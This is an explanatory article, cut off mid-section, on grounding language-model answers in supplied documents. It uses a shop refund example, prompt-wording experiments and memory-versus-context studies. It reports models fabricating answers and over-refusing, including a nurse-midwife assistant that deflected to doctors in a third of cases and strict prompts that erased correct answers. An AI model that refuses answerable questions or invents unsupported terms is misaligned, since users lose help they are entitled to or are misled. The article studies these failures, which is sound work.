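# Grounding language model answers in documents and live data, and the limits of prompting

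## What it means for an answer to be grounded

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The answer depends on the model's memory and its context. Memory is what the model absorbed in training and can state without any document. Research papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. Context is everything the model reads for one particular answer: instructions, documents, search results, the output of tools such as a database query, and earlier messages.

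A claim in an answer is grounded when the supplied text or data supports it. Companies want grounded answers because a model learns little or nothing about their prices, contracts and orders in training, and what it does learn may be out of date. The usual remedy is to put the relevant material in the context and tell the model to answer only from that. This often works, but the way a model produces text does not guarantee that its answer will be grounded.

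### How memory and context mix

At each step the model condenses the text so far, including the part of the answer it has already written, into a list of numbers $h_t$. It also stores a list $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, give the standard rule for the next token, which comes to

$$p(v \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{\exp(w_v^\top h_t)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u^\top h_t)}$$

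where $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is always positive, so every token gets some probability whether or not it occurs in the document. Software that picks the next token often discards the least likely candidates first, but it does so by probability alone and has no record of where a token's probability came from.

The document does shape $h_t$, often strongly. Text repeats itself a great deal: Godey and Artzi report that about 60% of the tokens in one popular training corpus have already appeared earlier in the same stretch of text, and models devote many of their internal components to copying. But this is a learned tendency and not a constraint. The same researchers added a second output component that can only point at tokens already in the context, and blended it with the ordinary prediction:

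$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}$$

The model recalculates $\lambda$ at every step. Models built this way were better at finding information in long texts, but they still mix in the ordinary prediction, and the copying component includes a mechanism for falling back on it when nothing in the context fits.

What a model remembers from training enters through the same calculation as the text in its context, and the output doesn't show which parts came from memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration of this. The paper introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a collection for relevant passages and placing them in the context before the model answers. Its system joined a small language model to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia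 passages, so each token of the output depended on the model's parameters, the question, a retrieved passage and the tokens already written. When the system wrote about Hemingway, the passage naming a novel mattered for the first token of the title and much less after that. The researchers suspected that the model was completing the title from memory. They gave the language model the opening words "The Sun" without any passages, and it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*.

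A model's memory can also conflict with its context. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reran experiments in which a prompt states, for example, that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeats the sentence without its last word for the model to complete. Some components pushed the output towards the falsehood in the prompt and others towards the remembered fact. The components that favoured the fact worked by suppressing copying in general, even when the statement in the prompt was correct. The models were small and old (GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B), so the details may not apply to current ones.

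Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that learning to predict the next token teaches a model to write plausible text, which a given document may not support. Later training can steer the model towards the document, but with side effects on other qualities people want from it.

### A return on day 19

An imaginary shop has two versions of its returns policy. The old one allows returns within 14 days of delivery. The current one, for orders delivered on or after 1 May, allows 30 days and deducts a 10% restocking fee. A customer receives a $240 order on 20 May and asks to return it on 8 June, 19 days later.

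Under the current policy, the refund is $216, which is $240 less a $24 fee. Under the old policy, the return window closed on 3 June, so the answer is a refusal. A model that relies on its memory of typical shops will probably offer the full $240, since shops commonly give full refunds for a month. Because the three sources lead to different answers, a refusal points to the old policy and $240 points to memory. Real cases are rarely this easy to trace. When the document and the model's memory agree, the answer alone can't show which one produced it.

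The case also shows why copied wording is a poor measure of grounding. The model has to work out the grounded answer, $216, which appears nowhere in the context, while $240 appears there as the price on the order record.

### The basic terms

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely usable test of whether a source supports a claim. The tester first rewrites the claim so that it stands on its own ("he was 25" becomes "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out"). The tester then puts "According to the source" in front of it and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree with the resulting sentence, at whatever level of confidence the tester has chosen. The source in this example gives only Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, but the claim passes because the test allows reasoning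 and arithmetic over the source. "According to the current policy and the order record, the refund is $216" passes for the same reason.

It is not always clear whether an answer is grounded. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know already that these three films make up the trilogy. Reading any text takes some background knowledge, so a model can never follow "answer only from the document" quite literally. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) requires that the context strictly support a response. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) includes a looser grading rubric, which accepts an inference that an ordinary reader would draw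 from several signals pointing the same way but rejects a claim that is merely plausible. The $240 refund fails both standards because it is only plausible.

An unsupported claim is one that nothing in the supplied material backs, even if it happens to be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an early study of machine-written summaries, separates two ways a model can produce one. The model can misrepresent what the document contains, as when a summary used words from a news article to call someone a "former London mayor", which distorted what the article said. Or it can add something the document never mentions, such as a first name. For the shop, the first kind would be a restocking fee of 15%, and the second a promise of store credit on top of the refund. A citation doesn't rule out either. In an example from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues,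 2026), a model cited a real paper on a question-answering test and described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

Fabrication is narrower. It means giving a specific answer to a question that the supplied material doesn't answer. Suppose the customer asks who pays the return postage, and neither policy mentions postage. "The shop will email you a prepaid label" is then a fabrication. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tests for this with two sorts of question, one about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents and one about details that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer to the first sort must be invented, which makes the failure easy to score. All 35 models tested fabricated some answers, and the best did so at a rate of 1.19% with fairly short documents.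 Roig also found that a model can be good at finding facts in the documents and still make up answers that aren't there.

The right response to the postage question is abstention, which means declining to answer because the supplied material is not enough. A language model's basic training requires a guess at every next word, so developers have to train it to abstain. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the mechanism in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that produces "I don't have enough information" is on by default, and the model answers only when a signal for a familiar subject switches that circuit off. The basketball player Michael Jordan triggers the signal, but the made-up name Michael Batkin does not. When the researchers activated the signal artificially, the model stated that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention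 when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. The experiment tested recall from memory, not answers from documents, and Anthropic notes that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. Still, it suggests one way a model could wrongly answer a refund question instead of abstaining, because refunds are such a familiar subject.

A model also fails when it abstains even though the supplied material contains the answer, which is called over-refusal. A vague answer can have much the same effect. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's third-quarter revenue fell, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The source fully supports this reply, but the reply gives none of the reasons requested. Their benchmark disqualifies such answers before it checks grounding.

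Hallucination, the popular word for all these failures, is best used with caution because researchers define it differently. Fan and colleagues count a claim as grounded if either the context or the model's memory supports it, so a correctly remembered fact is never a hallucination under their definition. Here, only the supplied material counts, which makes the same fact an unsupported claim.

### Grounded is not the same as true

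Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their test. It establishes whether a claim follows from a source, and someone else has to establish whether the source is any good. The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | True of the shop | False of the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The context holds the current policy, and the model offers $216 | The context holds only the old policy, and the model refuses the return |
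| Unsupported | The context holds no policy, and the model confirms that the return is still in time | The context holds no policy, and the model offers $240 |

A single paragraph can mix several kinds of claim. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) had models describe neighbourhoods from a short data sheet and labelled each claim by its origin and correctness. In a made-up passage that illustrates the labels, the population figure comes from the sheet and is right. "Over 90 restaurants" misreads the sheet, which lists 79. The name of the district, the Marais in Paris, is correct but comes from the model's memory. The three metro stations have no basis in the sheet, which has no transit data. This scheme checks claims drawn from the sheet only against the sheet, so an error in the sheet would pass as correct unless it was also checked against an outside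 source.

People tend to argue about answers that are correct but unsupported. In an example from Commey's *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a model receives a passage on the side effects of aspirin, reports three of them accurately, and adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, which is true but not in the passage. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) took a fairly relaxed view of such additions and suggested that they could lead to better summaries. Commey treats them as a critical failure, because the user can't check the claim against the sources provided and because the model's memory will sometimes be wrong. The relaxed view seems reasonable for general reading, but it is hard to defend for a company's own rules, because the habit of adding unsupported claims also produces bad answers. In another of Commey's examples,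 a model reads a list of features in a firm's Business plan and is asked whether the plan includes single sign-on. The model answers yes, although the list doesn't mention it.

RAG systems have given correct but unsupported answers since the first experiments in 2020. On one set of questions, the system answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy an answer from a passage, and it was an advantage for a general quiz.

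Their paper also shows the opposite case, an answer that is faithful to an outdated source. The researchers took 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With Wikipedia passages from 2016 in the index, it named the 2016 office-holder 70% of the time and the 2018 office-holder 4% of the time. With the 2018 passages, it named the 2018 office-holder 68% of the time. The paper presents this as an advantage, since replacing the index updates the answers without retraining the model. But a system that follows its documents closely will follow outdated ones just as closely, so a more faithful model won't help the shop if it still reads the old policy.

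A model that recalls many facts doesn't necessarily stick to a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models separately on grounding and on recalling facts from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro had similar grounding scores, 69.9% and 69.0%, but very different recall scores, 30.7% and 76.4%. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher than the smaller GPT-5 mini on recall (57.1% against 16.0%) but lower on grounding (36.2% against 58.3%). Newer models have since replaced these, but the scores are a reason not to choose a model for document work by how many facts it seems able to recall.

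### The means of grounding

The simplest way to ground an answer is to instruct the model to use only the supplied material and to say so when the material falls short. An instruction supplies no facts, so the next step is to paste in the relevant documents, here the returns policy. When there are too many documents to paste, a search has to pick out the relevant passages, and it may pick the old policy. Some facts aren't in any document and change by the hour, such as an order's delivery date or whether the shop has already refunded it. For those, the model has to query the live system, meaning the database or application that holds the current record. The model may still write $240 despite all these steps, so a separate program or model can check each claim in the finished answer against its sources. If the model is an agent, able to call tools and issue the refund itself, the shop also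 needs to check the action before it goes through and then confirm in the payment system that $216 left the account.

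## Writing the instruction: what wording changes and what it costs

An instruction such as "use only the policy below" is just more text in the context, so it can't guarantee a grounded answer. A model can fail to follow even a clear instruction when its memory strongly favors a different answer. Wording still makes a large difference with some models, but wording that reduces fabrication can also reduce the number of correct answers.

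### The wordings in use

The most common instruction limits the model to the supplied text. Google's *Prompt design strategies* has an example about a router with a slowly blinking yellow light. Without a document, the model gives general advice about restarting the router and modem. When the prompt includes the router's troubleshooting text and the line "Respond with only the text provided", the model copies the entry for that light, which begins with checking the Ethernet cable.

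An instruction to use "only the text" can be read as excluding outside facts alone or reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, a blanket "do not infer" or "do not guess" may stop a model from doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. The guide recommends telling the model to "perform calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text" and to use no outside information. But it also offers a much stricter prompt, for contexts that contradict the real world, which forbids any inference from the supplied facts. A model that followed that prompt literally could not work out the $216 refund for the shop's customer.

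Many prompts also give the model permission to abstain. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* lists this technique first and supplies wording such as "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." This gives the model a plausible way to continue other than a guess. Some models abstain only when the prompt tells them they can. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out that instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

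*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) compared versions of one prompt that differed only in how strongly they encouraged refusal and in how many of the worked examples ended in "UNANSWERED". These changes affected how often the model refused overall, though the questions tested its memory rather than its use of documents. A model that refuses more often may be no better at distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't.

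The prompt can also ask for quotations before the answer, which Anthropic recommends for documents longer than about 20,000 tokens. The model first extracts relevant passages word for word, then works only from those. Each new token depends on the text already written, and the quotations place the policy's exact words just before the answer. Alternatively, the model can draft the answer first, then look for a quotation to support each claim and delete any claim that has none.

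Some prompts have the model select text instead of writing its own. *SafeLLM* (2026), on safety-critical uses, includes a prompt that numbers the lines of a guideline and asks the model to finish with the numbers of the relevant ones, so that software can display the original lines. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) has the model copy every relevant sentence exactly, then uses a separate prompt to put the sentences in order. A model that returns only line numbers can't misstate a rule, though it can leave out the line that matters. It also can't give the result of a calculation, so the shop's customer would receive the 30-day rule and the 10% fee and have to work out the $216 herself.

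An older technique, from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, presents the context as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's opinion. For the shop, the prompt might read, "The returns manager wrote that customers have 30 days. In the manager's view, how long does this customer have?" The model could answer a general question about returns from memory, but only the context shows what the manager thinks. Zhou and colleagues also tried worked examples containing false facts, to show the model following a text even where the text was wrong. Both methods made models of the time markedly more faithful to the context without extra training. For Gemini 3, Google currently recommends the more direct approach of telling the model that the context is the only source of truth for the session.

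In *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023) put a label such as "(source 3626)" after each sentence of the context and asked the model for sources in its answer. The model couldn't have guessed the numbers, so a matching label showed that it had drawn on the text. Only one of 244 tagged answers cited no label. However, Feldman and colleagues accepted any answer with at least one valid label, and a model can attach a valid label to a claim that the labelled sentence doesn't support.

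### Two prompts for the returns desk

Suppose the shop's customer asks how much she will get back and who pays the postage. A weak prompt might be:

> Here are our returns policy and the customer's order. How much will she get back, and who pays the postage? Use only the policy. Do not infer anything.

"Use only the policy" excludes the order record, which holds the price and the delivery date. "Do not infer anything" forbids the subtraction that produces $216. And the prompt gives the model nothing to write about postage, which the policy doesn't mention, so it may guess. A stronger version is:

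> [Current returns policy]
>
> [Order record]
>
> Today is 8 June. The customer wants to return this order and asks how much she will get back and who pays the postage.
>
> For each question, first copy the relevant sentences of the policy. Then answer from those sentences and the order record, working out any dates and amounts you need.
>
> If the documents do not answer one of the questions, write "Our policy does not cover this" and still answer the other. Do not treat a missing rule as a yes or a no.
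>
> Do not add terms, amounts or promises from outside these documents.

The documents come first and the restrictions last because Google reports that Gemini 3 may drop a restriction that appears too early in a complex prompt. The line about missing rules follows OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which recommends defining what needs support, what counts as enough evidence and what to do when evidence is missing. The guide also cautions against treating missing evidence as a factual "no". Telling the customer that the shop does not pay for postage would be as unsupported as promising a prepaid label. Answering question by question also keeps the model from refusing the whole request because the documents don't cover postage.

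OpenAI advises keeping words like "never" and "only" for rules that have no exceptions. For a shop, the ban on outside terms has no exceptions, but a ban on inference would. Adding emphasis doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends stating each instruction once and reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests, although those tests involved coding, not answers from documents. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the newer GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more closely but is also more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads. A stray line in an old reply template could therefore matter more than it used to.

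### "Don't make it up" in long texts

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the drawbacks of a strict instruction. They condensed Balzac's novel cycle *La Comédie Humaine* to a range of lengths and inserted invented facts about its characters, so that the models could not answer from memory. Each model read the text and answered 30 questions in a single reply. The questions tested whether the model could repeat a fact stated in the text (extraction), draw a conclusion the facts support (inference) and avoid inventing an answer when the text has none (faithfulness).

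Both prompts told the model to give the most logical answer that clearly followed from the text if the text did not state one explicitly. The strict prompt added an instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the text neither stated nor implied the answer. The added instruction also prohibited "any assumption, inference beyond the text, or hallucination" and ended with "Don't make it up." Because the strict prompt introduced the set reply and the prohibition together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

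For the main comparison, the researchers varied the text length from 10% to 100% of each model's maximum and placed the facts together in one paragraph at ten different depths. Each cell in this table shows the percentage score under the standard prompt, then under the strict one.

| Model | Text length | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | All lengths | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
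| | Maximum | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 | 86 → 86 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | All lengths | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| | Maximum | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | All lengths | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| | Maximum | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 | 78 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | All lengths | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| | Maximum | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 86.9 |

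The strict prompt greatly changed ChatGPT-5-mini's scores, and at the maximum length its extraction fell by as much as its faithfulness rose. DeepSeek's faithfulness rose 4.5 points across all lengths, while its extraction fell by less than one point. Gemini's and Claude's scores barely changed. Even with the strict prompt, the four models invented answers to roughly 9% to 18% of the questions whose answers weren't in the text.

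Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the lost answers a "safety tax" and attribute them to over-refusal, which begins when a model's confidence in a fact falls below some threshold. The positions of the lost answers would fit that explanation. With the strict prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini began to fail on facts in the middle and later parts of the text once the text passed 60% of its maximum length. When text length and fact depth were both in their last quarter, its inference score fell to almost zero. Claude's performance varied with position under either prompt, and its inference score dropped to nearly 50% for facts in the middle. Gemini and DeepSeek extracted facts almost equally well from any position.

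Another experiment scattered ten facts through a text of maximum length, in nine patterns. When the facts clustered around the middle in a bell curve, ChatGPT-5-mini extracted 60% of them under the standard prompt and none under the strict one, while its faithfulness score rose from 80% to 100%. A model that replies "Not mentioned" to everything gets a perfect faithfulness score, so that score means little without the extraction score. In another centred pattern the model extracted nothing under either prompt, so the wording can't have caused that failure. Claude's inference score was at most 20% even when the facts lay mostly near the beginning and end of the text, so scattering facts seems to hurt performance separately from the difficulty of using facts in the middle. Gemini and DeepSeek did much better, with extraction scores of 70% or more in every pattern.

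The figures for scattered facts are rough, since each comes from a single run with ten questions of each kind. The main comparison is more reliable, with 100 runs per model and prompt. GPT-5-mini graded all the answers, and a human who regraded 60 of them agreed on 59. The researchers chose inexpensive models of the kind that companies use in bulk, and newer ones have since come out. The finding that carries over is that the same added instruction can help one model at little cost, have a high cost for another and do nothing for a third.

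### When a strict prompt pays

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the share of questions the documents can answer. With ChatGPT-5-mini at maximum length, the strict prompt raised faithfulness by 17 points and lowered extraction by 17. If a company receives 1,000 questions and its documents answer 900 of them, the strict prompt avoids $100 \times 0.17 = 17$ fabrications and loses $900 \times 0.17 = 153$ correct answers. The prompt is worthwhile only if a fabrication does more than nine times as much harm as a missed answer.

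In general, let $n_a$ be the number of answerable questions and $n_u$ the number of unanswerable ones. Let $\ell$ be the loss in correct answers and $g$ the gain in faithfulness, both as fractions. If a fabrication costs $C_f$ and a missed answer costs $C_m$, the strict prompt pays when

$$\frac{C_f}{C_m} > \frac{n_a\,\ell}{n_u\,g}.$$

The threshold falls to about 3.5 with ChatGPT-5-mini's averages over all lengths, and is 1.4 with DeepSeek's. If half the questions were unanswerable, ChatGPT-5-mini's threshold at maximum length would be 1, so the strict prompt would be worth using whenever a fabrication did more harm than a missed answer.

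If the shop spends $4 of staff time on each question the model fails to answer, then at a threshold of nine, a fabrication has to cost more than $36 for the strict prompt to be worthwhile. An invented promise of a prepaid label probably costs less than that unless it leads to a dispute, but an invented drug dose could cost far more.

This arithmetic assumes that the rates from a Balzac experiment carry over to the company's own documents and questions, and they may not. It also counts every lost answer as an abstention, although some may have been wrong answers, which do more harm. How much harm each does is also uncertain. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how users weigh a wrong but definite answer against no answer. It also cites an extreme case of the trade-off from a test of memory without documents. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the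 lowest hallucination rate among the questions it attempted, but it refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

### The opposite trade in Zanzibar

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes the reverse problem in a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs offline on an Android device and uses a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, to write answers from passages in 87 guideline documents. Under the original prompt, its answers told users to see a doctor in 32.7% of 312 test cases from Kenya, which is poor advice for a nurse who may be the only clinician present.

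The redesigned prompt told the model that the user was a clinician, treated emergencies as within its scope, and required concrete first steps before any advice to refer the patient. It also allowed the model to name standard drugs and doses. Deflections fell to 3.2%, and the answers conveyed 28% of the key facts, up from 14%. But a judging model rated 15.7% of the answers potentially harmful, up from 12.8%.

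To measure the effect on grounding without retrieval errors, Ren gave the model the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions. A hallucination detector flagged suspect answers, and a second model sorted them by type. The table shows how the counts changed from the original prompt to the redesigned one for Gemma 4 and two other models.

| Model | Refusals | Unsupported additions | Contradictions of the source |
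|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 27 → 7 | 28 → 55 | 51 → 44 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 14 → 103 | 96 → 105 | 91 → 88 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 → 0 | 59 → 90 | 16 → 21 |

With Gemma 4, the new prompt removed 20 refusals and added 27 unsupported claims. The model offered more clinical detail, some of which was not in the passages. The counts are small next to 2,989, but they cover only answers that the detector flagged, so the true numbers are probably higher. Ren judged the tradeoff worthwhile, which seems right given how often the original prompt had left nurses without help.

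The same wording affected the other models differently. The prompt was meant to prevent refusals, but Gemma 3n's rose from 14 to 103. A longer version that added a structure for the consultation cut the much larger Qwen model's unsupported additions to 22 but raised Gemma 3n's to 113. In the Kenyan cases, the judge rated 4 of Gemma 3n's answers dangerous under the original prompt, 11 under the new one and 15 under the longer version. Ren interprets this to mean that asking for more substance helps only a model that can supply it without making things up.

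### Prompt improvements that make things worse

Prompts often get longer as people add sensible-sounding rules. Commey tested the effect on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using five versions of a prompt and 30 cases for each of three tasks. On questions about a supplied document, Qwen passed 26 of 30 cases with the plain prompt and 9 after Commey added generic rules. Llama went from 19 to 22 on the same questions, a difference small enough to be chance. The same rules raised Qwen's score from 4 to 22 when the task was to extract data in a fixed format.

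The generic rules may have contradicted the task, so Commey wrote a version that explicitly preserved the instruction to use only the source. Qwen still passed only 21 cases with it, and Llama passed 16, down from 19. Changes of a few cases are weak evidence, but the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be luck. The tests checked for citation markers and expected terms, including the required wording for unknown answers, so an answer could fail without making an unsupported claim. Even so, the failures meant that the application had stopped doing what its owner wanted, and nobody would have known this from reading the new prompt, because it looked like an improvement.

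### Choosing a wording

The only dependable way to choose a prompt is to test the candidates on the model that will use them, with questions the documents answer and questions they don't. Testing only one kind would favour a prompt that always refuses or one that always answers. A real question can supply both kinds if it is tested once with the intact document and once with a copy that lacks the relevant passage. For the shop's refund question, the model should answer $216 when it has the full policy and abstain when the fee clause is gone. Some of the answerable questions should require arithmetic or facts from two places, since a ban on inference is likely to suppress those answers.

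The results need separate counts for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions so that the company can put its own rates, mix of questions and costs into the inequality above. Commey suggests a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. A set that size reveals only fairly large differences, because with 100 questions and a score of 90%, the margin of error is about six points either way. OpenAI recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests, which also shows which instructions are worth keeping. The whole test needs to be rerun after a change of model, because the wording that made Gemma 4 answer more often made Gemma 3n refuse seven times as often.

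## When the model's own memory competes with the supplied text

Testing can find the best wording for a given model, but even that wording only shifts probabilities, so the model can still answer $240.

A test called MemoTrap shows this conflict even when the instructions are clear. One prompt asks for a quotation ending in the word "early" and supplies the opening "Better late than", which is usually followed by "never". Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, found that LLaMA-30B gave the requested ending for only 25.8% of such prompts. FLAN-T5 11B, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, did so for 82%.

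Newer models follow such instructions much better, though not always when told to use their own knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five of them a sentence containing a false answer. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five gave the document's answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 still gave the document's answer in 6% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. The document-only result is encouraging, but each document stated its answer outright in one sentence, whereas the shop's $216 has to be calculated.

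### Setting memory against context

The standard experiment gives a model a passage that contradicts something it knows and counts which of the two it follows. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started from questions that a model already answered correctly and swapped the answer in the passage for another name. "The United States declared war on Germany" became "The United States declared war on Taiwan", and the question was whom the US fought in the First World War. They summed up the result in one number. If $m$ is the share of cases in which the model sticks to the remembered answer, and $s$ the share in which it gives the substitute, this memorization ratio is

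$$\frac{m}{m + s}.$$

The ratio ignores the many other answers that models gave. One model answered "the oiled bird" when given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the supplied text correctly.

Jeripity Venkata sums up the disagreement between studies by reporting that models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time in the work of Longpre and colleagues but followed the passage 96% of the time in a later experiment. The 47% is hard to match to the original paper, where models trained on general-knowledge questions returned to the remembered answer in up to 20% of cases and models trained on news questions in up to 75%. The 96% is easier to match, since *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a memorization ratio of 3.7% for ChatGPT when all the evidence contradicted its memory. The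 other seven models ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on the same questions.

### Does the kind of conflict explain the gap?

Some of the gap comes from how the false passages were made. Xie and colleagues tested both methods on the same models. After a name swap, one passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The mention of the monument reveals the swap. When the researchers had ChatGPT write a fluent false passage from scratch, the models that had kept their original answers after the swaps mostly gave the false passage's answer.

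The models differed too. Longpre and colleagues used T5 models trained on retrieved passages, and the less often those passages contained the answer, the more the model learned to ignore them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets for a model trained to read many passages at once.

Jeripity Venkata proposes that researchers have been comparing three different situations, and that whether the model follows the document depends on something different in each. If the document appears alone, it depends on the document's quality. If the model has already committed to an answer, it depends on how well the model has learned the fact. If the task names the source to use, it depends on the task. The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer, with 450 questions in the first two columns and 100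 in the last.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The situation clearly matters, but its effect is harder to isolate in the middle column, where the prompt also included a notice that a new source disagreed. Jeripity Venkata also acknowledges that the experiment never varied document quality, the part of the proposal meant to explain the gap between 47% and 96%.

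In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) varied the context given to 31 models. Replacing a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the answer in the context, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. That supports the proposal, but other changes that should have been irrelevant had effects just as large. Rephrasing the question, for instance as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" for the model to complete, changed reliance on memory by up to 95 points. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one small model's use of the context from 29% to 93%, but lowered it in some other models by more than 25 points.

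Expressed in the same terms, the famous gap in reliance on memory is 47% against 4%, or 43 points. A change of phrasing can produce a larger gap within one kind of conflict, so the three situations explain only part of the disagreement. The laboratory figures also don't carry over directly to business use. Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that conflicts are rare in documents that a real search returns, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models resist their context.

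### What strengthens the pull of memory

Models are less likely to give up well-known facts when a document contradicts them, at least once they have stated those facts. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 gave up its own earlier answer 94.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 71.0% for the most popular ones. When the models were given the document without an earlier answer, popularity made almost no difference to four of the five. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models relied more on memory for countries whose names appear more often in text. The largest, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern, although larger models tended to rely more on memory overall.

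Facts that change, such as prices and returns policies, may be even harder to override. Augenstein's group found that models accepted false statements about things that never change more readily than new information about things that change regularly, perhaps because training had left several competing versions of the changing facts in memory. Changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found none, but those questions were mostly about settled matters such as who directed a film.

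How confidently the passage states a claim also affects whether the model follows it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B that familiar objects had the wrong colour. When the prompt stated this firmly, for example by saying that the grass was "definitely" purple, the model followed it 90% of the time. When the prompt called the same claim an unverified rumour, the model followed it 14% of the time. Models are also less likely to follow the context when its claims are implausible. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rejected a claim that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

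The $240 refund combines several of these conditions. Training must have reinforced the habit of full refunds many times. The model is more likely to follow that habit if the policy reads "a restocking fee may apply" than if it reads "we deduct 10% from every refund". If the assistant told the customer she would get $240 back before the software supplied the policy, that earlier answer also competes with the policy. Putting the policy in the context before the first reply avoids that problem.

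### Inside the model

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers initially sorted some of these heads into "context heads", which favour what the prompt states, and "memory heads", which favour what the model learned in training. They could then shift the model's answer by switching off one group.

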